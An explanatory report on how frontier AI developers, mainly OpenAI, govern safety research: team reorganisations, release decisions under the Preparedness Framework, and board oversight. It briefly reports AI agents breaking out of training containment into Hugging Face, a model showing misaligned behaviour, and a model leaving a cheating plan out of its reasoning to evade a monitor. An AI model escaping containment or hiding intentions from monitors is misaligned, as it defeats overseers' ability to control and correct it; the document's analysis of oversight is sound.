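# Internal governance of safety research at large AI developers

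## How is a large AI developer organised, and who works on safety?

A handful of companies train the world's most capable AI models and also employ many of the people who study how those models could do harm. People in the field call them frontier developers, meaning companies that train models at or near the highest capability of the day. Five matter most: OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google DeepMind, which develops Google's Gemini models; Meta; and Microsoft, which trains its own models and also sells access to OpenAI's. The internal governance of safety research is how such a company decides what its researchers may publish and whether their findings delay a product.

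AI developers test their own products, as drug companies do, but a drug company must submit its results to a regulator and wait for approval before selling a drug. No American regulator has to approve an AI model before release, so much depends on what happens among people inside the developer, who have different jobs and different bosses.

### From training to release

*Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) divides a model's life into three stages. In the research stage, staff train and test the model in closed environments. Employees then use it for practical work during internal deployment, and people outside the company get access during external deployment. The model must pass a safety review before moving to each new stage. Other developers use different names for the stages but follow much the same order.

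A developer knows least about how a model will behave during training, so at that stage it relies mostly on containment. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the training environment. It rebuilt these containment systems after its agents (models that carry out tasks on their own with software tools) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, in July 2026.

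Research leaders at this stage want the training run to continue, since a pause leaves very expensive chips idle. Safety researchers want copies of the half-trained model and enough time to examine them. Security engineers want as few people as possible near the weights, the numbers that make up the model, because anyone who copies the weights has the model. For similar reasons, OpenAI promised in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) to segment information more tightly inside the company. Segmentation protects the weights, but it can also mean that fewer employees hear about a safety problem. Lawyers care about where the training data came from and what the company is writing down. Product managers mostly want a release date. Policy staff, who deal with governments, and communications staff, who deal with the press, have little to do until something goes wrong.

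For some years, developers have had rules about when to halt development. These rules appear in their safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it must do when a model has them. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compared these published frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. One shared feature it lists is a commitment to halt development if a worrying capability appears before the safeguards for it exist. OpenAI has since proposed going further. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, it argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the phase of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case, a structured argument, backed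 by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI calls that standard "aspirational", so it should not be taken as a description of current practice.

A model that writes code for the company's engineers has tools and access that a chatbot on a phone lacks, but internal deployment is easy to overlook because no customer is involved. OpenAI now monitors every internal deployment in which a model uses tools. Researchers want to use a new model immediately because it speeds up their own work, and product managers want colleagues to find the bugs before customers do. The security team wants narrow permissions and complete logs, and lawyers must determine which legal duties already apply to a model that nobody outside the company has seen. Policy staff may want a government agency to test the model early (OpenAI reached agreements with the American and British AI safety institutes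 in 2024), while communications staff would rather nobody outside heard about it yet.

Product managers have the most at stake in a public release. They want the model to launch on time and not refuse too many harmless requests. Researchers want credit and, often, a paper. Communications staff want an account of the model that journalists can follow and, preferably, won't find alarming. Security engineers worry about theft and about customers who will use the model to attack others. Policy staff want the company to keep the promises they made to governments on its behalf. No company publishes a list of these priorities. They are inferred from what each job is for, and many individuals don't fit the pattern.

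The lawyers' interest is better documented. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a second rulebook, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices line up with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models. Its older Preparedness Framework remains in force. According to the new framework, the older one covers practices that go beyond the law and may define catastrophic risk differently. A company has an obvious reason to keep the two separate, because a regulator can hold it to the legal document. The general counsel, the head of safety systems and the chief information security officer can each propose changes to the new framework, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, a secondary account.

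Developers also often change a model after its first release. They increasingly update models without retraining them from scratch, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, and OpenAI wants automated tests that can keep up with the updates.

### Who does safety work

It is more useful to sort safety staff by what they produce than by their place on an organisation chart, because their output determines who else in the company cares about their results. Organisation charts also change often. In 2023 OpenAI divided safety work by type of model. MediaNama's *OpenAI to establish a Safety Advisory Group for reviewing frontier AI models* (2023) describes one team for existing products such as ChatGPT, a second (Preparedness) for frontier models, and a third (Superalignment) for future superintelligent models.

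Alignment researchers try to make models do what their developers intend, and they produce papers and training methods. Much of their recent work concerns monitorability, which is how reliably a model's written reasoning and actions reveal what it is doing. In OpenAI's example, a monitor can catch a model that plans to cheat on a task if the model writes the plan in its reasoning, but has much less evidence to use if the model leaves the plan out. A company can use an alignment result to improve its product without publishing it, by changing how it trains the next model.

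Evaluators test models for dangerous capabilities and report the results. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement as the three areas its evaluators track. To qualify for tracking, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what existing tools allow, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. The framework has two thresholds. A model at the "High" level needs sufficient safeguards before release, and a model at the "Critical" level needs them during development as well. The head of preparedness leads this work, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025). Evaluators affect launches more directly than other safety staff do, because a bad test result triggers a written rule.

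Product safety and abuse teams write the usage rules, build the filters that block dangerous requests, and investigate customers who misuse the product. Responsibility for a risk can move between these teams and the evaluators. OpenAI's 2023 framework tracked persuasion, the capacity of a model to change people's beliefs. It allowed the company to deploy only models that scored "medium" or below once safeguards were in place, so a high persuasion score could have blocked a launch. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework and left it to rules on model behaviour, a restriction on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. There is a reasonable case for the change, because persuasion causes harm slowly and the new criteria favour sudden or irreversible harms. But it moved responsibility for persuasion from evaluators, whose tests could block a launch,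 to staff who mostly act after release.

Other staff study how models affect society, including their effects on jobs, elections, and users who grow attached to them. Anthropic's Societal Impacts team is one example. These staff produce surveys, usage statistics, and economic studies. Their findings seldom correspond to a threshold in a safety framework, so they are rarely a formal reason to delay a launch. When these staff meet resistance, it is more likely to be over publication.

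### What a company can release or withhold

The most familiar output of safety work is the research paper, which a company can usually publish or withhold as it likes. A system card is published with a model and describes its safety tests and safeguards. OpenAI's cards for GPT-4o and o1-preview, for example, covered outside testers' attempted attacks on the models, evaluations of severe risks, and the measures the company took in response.

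A risk report gives a fuller argument about how dangerous a model is and whether its safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI writes Capabilities Reports and Safeguards Reports, which The Decoder describes as the basis for deployment decisions. Under European rules, it also produces Safety and Security Model Reports. Blockport says these European reports are reconsidered at least every six months for the most capable models. An incident report explains something that has already gone wrong, such as the break-in at Hugging Face.

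There is also the model itself. A company can withhold any one of these while releasing the others. It can launch a model and hold back an embarrassing paper about it, or do roughly the reverse, as OpenAI did in 2026 when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra and said so publicly. People who talk about a company "suppressing safety research" tend to conflate these cases, although those who decide whether to publish a paper may have no part in deciding whether to launch a model.

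### Advising, deciding, vetoing, reviewing

Four kinds of power shape these decisions, and OpenAI's rules include an example of each. Two of them are the power to advise and the power to decide. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of company leaders, recommends what safeguards a model needs. Management can approve or reject the recommendation. In corporate governance, the authority to settle a question is called a decision right, and even a committee of distinguished experts may lack it.

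The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board holds the power to veto, which lets it delay a release until the company has dealt with its concerns. It cannot use this power to get a paper published. The committee also has to know about a problem before it can object, and under the 2024 arrangements it is briefed on the test results for major releases by the company's leadership. This dependence is awkward because the committee exists partly to check those same leaders. OpenAI reduced it somewhat by promising the committee regular contact with the safety and security teams.

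The same committee receives reports on how models behave after launch. This power to review afterwards is the committee's weakest over the model in question, because customers already have that model. It is perhaps the most useful for the next model, because the committee can ask for something different.

OpenAI wrote in its November 2026 account that its determinations at each stage "may be reviewed" with the advisory group. That wording leaves unclear how often these reviews happen and who chooses the cases.

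### Who controls the developers

OpenAI and Anthropic are stand-alone developers whose whole business is AI, and each has built an unusual structure to keep investors from making the final decisions. Both are public benefit corporations, which The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders* describes as businesses that must consider interests beyond those of their shareholders. This legal form requires directors to weigh safety against profit but does not specify how they should balance the two.

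OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019, according to its *Our structure*. Since October 2025 the nonprofit has been the OpenAI Foundation and the business has been OpenAI Group PBC. OpenAI states in *Built to benefit everyone* that the Foundation controls the business. The Foundation holds only about a quarter of the stock and Microsoft roughly 27%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI restructures under new foundation, Microsoft takes 27 percent stake*, but the Foundation has control because it has the right to appoint the company's directors. OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June 2026 but left the timing open, the Los Angeles Times reported in *What ChatGPT maker OpenAI's IPO plans mean for the future* (2026).

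Anthropic went public first, and its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that a body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors. The seven co-founders, through a company of their own, hold 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other directors. Amazon and Google each own a stake worth more than $100 billion, but Anthropic's prospectus, *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), describes a class of shares without general voting rights, held mainly by strategic business partners.

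On paper, financially disinterested trustees choose the majority of Anthropic's board, but how much power this gives them is debatable. NDTV Profit notes in *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* that the trust cannot dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and has to work through the directors it picks. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, which carries a Reuters report, says that Anthropic used an exemption in Nasdaq's rules to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the board committee for nominations and governance. Ordinary investors have little say in these arrangements, while the founders have a great deal and are not subordinate to the trust.

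Google DeepMind and the AI laboratories of Meta and Microsoft are parts of much larger listed companies. Google's parent, Alphabet, owns Google DeepMind outright, and Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold special shares that carry about half of its votes. Mark Zuckerberg has a majority of the votes at Meta. Microsoft has no controlling shareholder, so its board answers to many investors. A safety researcher in one of these laboratories works for a company whose lawyers, press officers and board also deal with businesses such as search, advertising, social networks or office software.

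Founder control lets a chief executive accept a costly delay or ignore people who ask for one. Meta pushed back for years against shareholders who raised children's safety at annual meetings, then agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about it, as The Straits Times recalled in *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*.

In November 2026 California sued OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quoted the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on an internal culture that puts growth and fast development ahead of safety. The same month, on the day of Anthropic's listing, Dario Amodei promised to take as long as necessary over training and deployment and not to bend to business or political pressure, according to Hindustan Times's *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. No court has yet tested Bonta's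 allegation, and Amodei's promise will require no sacrifice until a model is late. To judge either statement, one has to know who can keep an alarming finding by one of the company's researchers from coming out, who can stop the model, and on what grounds.

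## Does it matter where the safety team sits?

A researcher who finds something alarming normally tells a manager first, and the same manager often decides what the researcher works on next. Journalists and departing staff have therefore paid close attention to where OpenAI places its safety teams in its organisation. A team's position matters insofar as it determines who sets the researchers' priorities, who gives them computing power and who promotes them, all of which is hard to infer from the team's name.

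### Separate, embedded or coordinated

A company can set up a separate safety team with its own head and budget. The head chooses the projects, divides up the computing power and decides on promotions, so a researcher can spend a year on a problem that no product manager cares about without harming their career. But the head still has to get the budget from someone, usually the chief executive or the head of research. The team may also hear about a new model late, because other people are building it.

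Safety staff who work inside research or product teams see the model early and can change how it is trained. But the manager responsible for the model also sets their priorities, decides how much computing power safety work gets, and writes their performance reviews. A safety researcher who delays the model may therefore hurt their own chances of promotion.

Some companies leave safety staff in many teams and add a small central group to coordinate them. The group writes common standards, collects results and proposes priorities, while the managers of the host teams keep control of computing power and promotion. The group can ask for a test, but it needs senior support if a host team doesn't want to run one. Someone does need to coordinate the work. A former OpenAI employee quoted in Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* said they could never tell what the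 company had promised on safety, whether it had kept those promises, or who was working on them.

Companies mix these arrangements, so closures of ethics teams that look alike from outside can have different effects. In November 2023 Meta broke up its central Responsible AI team and sent most of the members to the group that builds its generative AI products. Earlier that year Microsoft had eliminated its Ethics and Society team, whose staff helped product designers apply the company's AI principles, but kept its central Office of Responsible AI, which writes the rules.

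In 2024, Google DeepMind gathered its safety researchers into one organisation for AI safety and alignment inside the laboratory. Their position depends on who runs the laboratory, and its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, stepped down in August 2026, according to Fortune (2026). At Anthropic, the Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous capabilities, was part of the policy division in 2025 rather than research.

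### OpenAI's teams from 2023 to 2026

OpenAI has tried all of these arrangements in about three years. By the end of 2023 it had the three teams described earlier: Safety Systems, Preparedness and Superalignment. They replaced a trust and safety division whose head, Dave Willner, had stepped down that July, according to techyes' *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* (2023).

OpenAI's Superalignment team appeared to be fully separate. OpenAI founded it in July 2023 to work out how to control AI systems far more capable than people, and chose its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike, to lead it. The company promised to give the team, over four years, 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then.

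The team had famous leaders and a public pledge from OpenAI, but it did not control its own budget. About half a dozen people familiar with the team told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI never kept the pledge and that the company's leadership repeatedly turned down the team's requests for the specialised chips used to train and run AI models. *The New Yorker* later investigated OpenAI for 18 months and put the team's share of computing power at 1 to 2%, according to daily.dev's summary, *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here's what OpenAI actually spent*.

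Those percentages are hard to compare directly. On one reading of the pledge, the team would get 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by mid-2023, spread evenly over four years, or 5% a year. That would be an even smaller share of the larger stock of chips the company had by 2024. So the shortfall may be less extreme than the difference between 20% and 1% or 2%. The refused requests are harder to explain away, because they mean that somebody outside the team was still deciding, case by case, what it could run.

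Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", as Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety*. OpenAI explained that it had folded the researchers into its broader research arm. Two weeks later, Holmes took that explanation seriously in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, but granted that critics had good reason to doubt the new structure would give safety enough priority.

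In October 2024 OpenAI broke up AGI Readiness, a team that advised the company and the wider world on preparing for artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI defines AGI roughly as autonomous systems that can do most economically valuable work. The team's leader, Miles Brundage, was resigning, partly over limits on what he could publish. Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, reports that the team's economists went to OpenAI's new chief economist and the rest to various other teams. A spokesperson wished Brundage well in his independent research, but Meyer quotes no reason from the company for ending the team.

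What happened to the work is a separate question from what happened to the staff. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified about this in 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. OpenAI let members of the disbanded teams look for other jobs inside the company, The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports, but Campbell saw none that would let her do the work she wanted to do, and she left. Others had better luck. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that some Superalignment staff had moved to teams where they could continue with similar projects. (The Mendocino Voice's account has Campbell hearing only at the end of 2024 that Superalignment would go. Reports from May of that year already had it dissolved, and Courthouse News gives only her own departure that late date.)

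Mission Alignment probably doesn't belong in the same list. OpenAI set it up in September 2024 under Joshua Achiam to promote the company's mission of making AGI benefit all of humanity. OpenAI dispersed the team's seven employees early in 2026, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, and Achiam became "chief futurist". The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* (2026) dates the change to February and calls the team Superalignment's successor. That description seems generous, because Mission Alignment was seven people with a broad brief to promote the mission, while Superalignment had a technical problem to solve and a claim on a fifth of the company's computing power.

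The July 2026 reorganisation affected far more of the people who test and train models. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, told staff that he was leaving. His work had covered model alignment and preparedness evaluations for dangerous capabilities. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, moved the safety teams under Mia Glaese, according to a memo seen by Zeff, who broke the news in *WIRED*. Glaese had been vice president of research and head of alignment, and became vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems under her. Glaese reports to Chen, according to the commentary *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety*.

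Safety had probably lost its independence at OpenAI before the July change. Months earlier, The Information had reported that safety answered to Chen and security to the company's president, Greg Brockman, according to Intelligibberish's *Sam Altman Hands Off AI Safety to Build Data Centers* (2026). Intelligibberish is a weak source, but if it relayed the report correctly, the July change put a layer between the head of safety and Chen and left him at the top.

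Chen is also not responsible for selling the models. Brockman led the product teams and took on sales strategy in July, and in November he still ran the applied division while Chen ran research, according to Sostav's *OpenAI реорганизовала подразделение робототехники и перевела сотрудников в другие отделы*, a Russian account of a *Fortune* report. A safety evaluator at OpenAI therefore answers to someone who wants better models sooner. This is a conflict of interest, but a milder one than answering to someone with a revenue target.

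### Did OpenAI disband the Preparedness team?

The Preparedness team, which assessed whether models could cause catastrophes, was unsettled well before the dispute over its end. OpenAI reassigned its first head, Aleksander Mądry, in July 2024. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, left the post in spring 2025 to become an intern on a healthcare team. A spokesperson then told Obsolete that preparedness work was spread across several teams and that governance had moved to the Safety Advisory Group. In February 2026 OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic to lead the team, according to Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli*. After the July reorganisation, the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ reported that OpenAI was keeping the head of preparedness post.

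In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July. Dent (2026) relayed the report in *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*. According to the Financial Times, senior people in existing teams took over subjects such as biological risk and cybersecurity, and Scandinaro turned to the risks of self-improving AI systems.

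"We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," an OpenAI spokesperson said in a statement given to both Constantin (2026), for *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, and ETV Bharat (2026), for *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team*. The company said its research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Jain, whom it now called its head of safety. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report when Constantin added the denial to the article on 18 August.

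The two sides disagree about whether a Preparedness team still exists. Constantin points out that neither disputes that OpenAI has divided the work by subject among senior staff in existing teams. Both accounts could be accurate if OpenAI counts several leaders with a common boss as a team and the Financial Times doesn't. The arrangement sounds a lot like the one OpenAI's spokesperson described sixteen months earlier, so it is doubtful how much changed in July.

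OpenAI's statement leaves open the more useful question of whether anyone below Jain has the job of considering all the risks together. Constantin concluded in the original article that no single team now does. Some risks involve more than one specialty. The July break-in at Hugging Face, for example, exposed both a containment failure and a cybersecurity problem, and a specialist in one could have missed the other.

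### Integration against independence

Chen's argument for integration is about timing. In the memo, he wrote that OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them more often, which made safety work harder to coordinate. In a statement to Zeff, he said integration would give safety "an earlier and more direct role in shaping key model, product, and launch decisions."

Where a safety team sits affects how much it can change about a model. A team that first sees a model when it is nearly finished can approve it, ask for filters around it, or try to delay it when a delay is most disruptive. A researcher who is there during training can change what the model is rewarded for before bad behaviour becomes established. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 in the same week as the reorganisation and acknowledged that it showed concerning forms of misaligned behaviour compared with earlier models. Better access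 for safety researchers during training might have prevented some of that behaviour.

A critic of integration would ask whether anyone involved in the same launch had enough standing to hold the model back. The Next Web reports, in general terms, critics' argument that a safety team inside research has less leverage to delay or block a product. A manager with a launch date rarely needs to overrule a reviewer, because the manager can assign the reviewer other work or put a long test behind a training run in the queue for chips. In either case no one has suppressed anything, and a board may have no decision to review. The shorter release cycles Chen mentioned make coordination more necessary, but they also give managers more reason to cut back on tests.

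Control over researchers' jobs adds to the pressure, although the head of a safety team can exercise that control too. One of three safety researchers OpenAI fired in October 2026 says the head of safety delivered the news, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

Superalignment was about as separate as a team inside a company can look, yet Fortune reported that it still could not get its chips, which weakens the case for independence. Mądry's case suggests that a leader's personal standing may matter as much as their position on the organization chart. A former senior employee told Obsolete that at one point Mądry was the only person in a safety role at OpenAI "who was empowered at all". That is one anonymous opinion, but it would explain why colleagues were alarmed when Mądry was moved, even though his team stayed in place.

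Where safety staff should sit probably depends on their job. Alignment researchers need to change how a model is trained, so they lose a great deal if they sit apart from the people training it. Evaluators judge the trained model, and they have more to lose if the person whose model they are judging controls their time. They can have early access to a model without reporting to the person who builds it. Chen's argument is persuasive for alignment research but much less so for evaluation. The July reorganisation put both under the same research executives.

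### What would count as evidence

Most public discussion relies on headcounts and departures. Goldman reported Kokotajlo's estimate that OpenAI's staff working on AGI safety fell from about 30 to about 16 during 2024. The estimate is useful because it comes from a former insider, but it leaves out people who worked on the safety of current products and doesn't show whether the remaining 16 each had more or less computing power than before.

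Departures are ambiguous too, because many people outside safety also left. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI lost Heidecke, Achiam, its head of ethics and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams. It also lost its chief revenue officer, its former chief operating officer and Sam Altman's deputy over the same period, according to Axios's *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). One of Axios's sources called the departures an overdue clearing of underperforming leaders. Axios also relayed a *WIRED* report that the teams overseeing alignment for the most powerful models were going through a messy reorganisation. That is more troubling than the number of exits, because it could have kept the remaining staff from doing their jobs.

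Even job titles can mislead readers about a person's role in safety work. Mint's *Who is David Robinson?* describes Robinson, who left OpenAI in autumn 2026, as having led the Safety Systems team since 2024, but Heidecke was head of safety systems for most of that time. Robinson worked on safety transparency, including system cards, so his exit may affect what the public learns about a model more than how OpenAI tests it.

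The two arguments make different predictions that a company could check. If Chen is right, safety staff should have been getting access to unfinished models sooner since July 2026 than they did before, and OpenAI should be able to identify changes in training that those staff caused. If the critics are right, the safety team's requests for computing power should be refused more often as a launch approaches, and evaluators who raised objections should be promoted less often than colleagues who didn't. A company's records of chip use, model access and performance reviews presumably contain most of this information.

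The number of launches a safety team blocks would not show whether it matters where the team sits. A low number could mean that a well-integrated team fixes models early, or that the team has learned not to make trouble. To tell these cases apart, an investigator would need to know when someone first raised each concern and what the company changed as a result.

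## Who decides whether a model is released?

At OpenAI, the chief executive or someone the chief executive picks makes the decision. Executives also decide at the other four developers, as far as their documents show. The companies differ in how many executives must agree and in how much of the procedure they have published.

### From a test result to a launch at OpenAI

OpenAI has published the most detail about its procedure, in the *Preparedness Framework*, which it last updated in April 2025. The framework applies to every frontier model that the company plans to release. It also applies to agents that only OpenAI's staff will use, if they are substantially more capable than earlier systems. A change to an existing model can also bring it under the framework, for example if OpenAI publishes the weights or lets customers retrain it. Smaller models derived from one that stayed below the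 High threshold are normally exempt. In unclear cases, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) decides whether the framework applies, which is one of the few questions on which it has the final say.

OpenAI's evaluators start with automated tests. For each test, they decide in advance what score would suggest that the model has reached a dangerous level of capability. They are supposed to give the model the best software tools available and to use a version that almost never refuses a request, because a determined attacker would find ways around refusals. OpenAI treats even these results as a lower bound on what the model can do. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) in a Capabilities Report.

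The SAG can conclude that the model has or hasn't crossed a threshold, or it can ask for a "deep dive", a slower study that might involve laboratory work or attacks by outside experts. The group considers how sound the tests were as well as the scores. This is sensible because some tests are bad, but it also lets anyone who dislikes a result dispute the test behind it.

For a model above the High threshold, staff also write a Safeguards Report. It lists the ways the model could contribute to severe harm, matches each one to a safeguard, presents evidence that the safeguards work, and estimates the remaining risk. The SAG can then recommend release, ask for more testing of the safeguards, or find them inadequate and propose stronger ones or a narrower release. OpenAI asks the group to keep its demands "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while reducing the risk.

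Every recommendation goes to "OpenAI Leadership", which OpenAI defines as "the CEO or a person designated by them". This person decides whether to launch, accepts any remaining risk, and provides the resources to carry out the framework. The definition would allow the CEO to designate someone who also runs the product waiting for the model.

### The advisers and the person they advise

OpenAI has described the SAG's membership in slightly different ways. The framework describes a group of "OpenAI leaders", *Updating our Preparedness Framework* refers to "internal safety leaders", and *Paris summit update on voluntary commitments* (2025) calls the group a cross-functional body. The framework doesn't give the group's size or its members' names, and it doesn't reserve any seats for safety staff.

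OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can reappoint them. It also appoints the chair, and OpenAI expects that role to rotate. The chair makes the group's final decisions when needed, so a chair could presumably recommend a launch that most members opposed. Replacing members brings in people who haven't grown used to approving launches, but a member who wants another term needs the approval of the leaders whose launches they have been reviewing.

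Leadership can also decide without the SAG. OpenAI states this "for the avoidance of doubt" and adds that the group cannot "filibuster". Without this rule, the group could block a decision by never finishing its work, which would give an advisory committee a veto it was never granted. Making one person responsible for the outcome also has some value. The need to act quickly is a weaker justification, because the framework already has a fast track for urgent risks and the rule also covers ordinary launches.

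OpenAI promises to document the decisions and reasoning of its Safety Advisory Group (SAG). Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the SAG's recommendation, with exceptions for very sensitive information. For major releases, OpenAI commits to publishing the scope of its tests, the results in each tracked area and its reasons for releasing the model. If the model is above the High threshold, it also describes the safeguards. It does not commit to publishing the SAG's recommendation, so a chief executive who overruled the group would not clearly have to tell anyone outside the company.

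### How OpenAI's rules have changed since 2023

AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* dates the original framework to 18 December 2023, about a month after the board dismissed and then reinstated Sam Altman as chief executive. *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol* reports that the board was at the top of the hierarchy and that the chief executive appointed the SAG's members for one-year terms. Power was therefore distributed much as it is in the 2025 version.

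OpenAI changed its standard for release in 2025. Until then, it checked that a model stayed within the old "medium" limit by rerunning the capability tests with the safeguards in place. It called that method "flawed" and replaced it with the SAG's judgment that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The technical reason is a good one. A model that refuses every dangerous question in a test gets a low score, but the score doesn't show how long the refusals would hold up against someone who kept trying. The new standard addresses the right issue, but it is harder for an outsider to check, because people can disagree about what is sufficient in a way that they can't about whether a score is "medium".

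The *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI's May 2026 document for regulators, covers much smaller disasters than the company's *Preparedness Framework* does. The *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The risks in the *Frontier Governance Framework* include a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. A model could therefore raise no concern under the *Preparedness Framework* and still pose a risk that OpenAI has told regulators it will manage.

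In the newer document, OpenAI commits not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds an acceptable level. On who makes deployment decisions, the document refers to the appendix of the Preparedness Framework, which leaves them with the chief executive. It does give some people new roles. The directors of OpenAI Ireland Limited, the subsidiary that provides the models in the European Union, oversee the risks there. The legal department runs the process for changing the document, and important changes go to the Irish directors and to the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) of the OpenAI Foundation's board. OpenAI must publish those changes within 30 days.

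The newer framework covers harmful manipulation, a year after OpenAI removed persuasion from the older one. Its inclusion is unlikely to delay many launches. OpenAI describes its approach as exploratory and prefers to address the problem mainly by monitoring models after release.

In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework because most of it dated from December 2023 and no longer suited the systems it was building (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published the same day, cites the Hugging Face break-in and early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. OpenAI does not appear to have published the rewritten framework by late November.

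The delay is awkward because OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. It also promised to halt development of such a model until it had specified adequate safeguards. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI designated Astra as Critical under the existing framework and set out the required safeguards in the same post, *Path to Astra*. This may well comply with the letter of the promise, because the framework requires OpenAI to specify safeguards but doesn't say where, and nobody outside management has to approve them.

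OpenAI has introduced other rules in the same way. Constantin describes a new monitoring system that samples every token (roughly, a word or part of a word) the model processes and is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of worrying activity. It adds about 20% to computing costs. OpenAI now requires it for all reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as one called Sol. At the end of September, OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify its requirements for safety documentation during training.

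The staged reviews OpenAI described in November 2026 cover more decisions than the 2025 procedure, but they may involve the SAG less. Under the 2025 framework, the SAG receives the Capabilities Report for every covered model, while in the November account the SAG's involvement is optional. There may now be too many decisions for one committee, in which case someone below the SAG is making some of them. It would be useful to know whether that person works for the team that wants to use the model.

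### The board committee that can stop a release

OpenAI can release a new model without waiting for the SSC's approval. Under the Preparedness Framework, the committee has "visibility" into the company's processes, can review decisions and can demand reports, while the full board can reverse a decision or order a different course. According to Cadena 3's *OpenAI incorpora a un destacado investigador crítico de la IA*, the SSC has the last word on releases, but that is true only if the committee chooses to intervene.

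The committee's stronger powers come from two state governments. OpenAI's nonprofit is incorporated in Delaware and based in California, and the attorneys general of both states supervise charities. They could have challenged the restructuring of October 2025, but agreed not to after OpenAI accepted conditions. Kathy Jennings of Delaware set out the conditions in a statement of no objection, and Rob Bonta of California did so in a memorandum of understanding.

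Under these conditions, the SSC stays a committee of the nonprofit. It can order the company to add safeguards or halt a release, even when the company's own thresholds would allow the release. This power goes further than the Preparedness Framework, because the committee can act without the full board and doesn't have to show that anyone broke a rule. On questions of safety and security, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' returns.

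The conditions also require the committee's chair to be a director of the nonprofit but not of the business. The chair can observe the business's board meetings and receives the information that its directors regularly get. The nonprofit had a year to ensure that at least two of its directors, including the chair, were not also on the business's board. Without this rule, the same people could approve a commercial plan and then supervise its safety.

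OpenAI created the committee in May 2024 with Altman as a member. He left that September, when OpenAI made it an independent board committee under Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University. The other members then were Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony.

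Paul Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026 and is a non-voting observer on the board of the business. He would therefore count towards the two outside directors that the attorneys general required, and he joined about seven weeks before the deadline. He worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, helped invent the method of training models on human feedback, and later founded the Alignment Research Center (TuttoTech, *Paul Christiano entra nel consiglio OpenAI*, 2026). He will continue to advise the US government but will recuse himself there from model evaluations and from matters involving OpenAI, according to Cadena 3.

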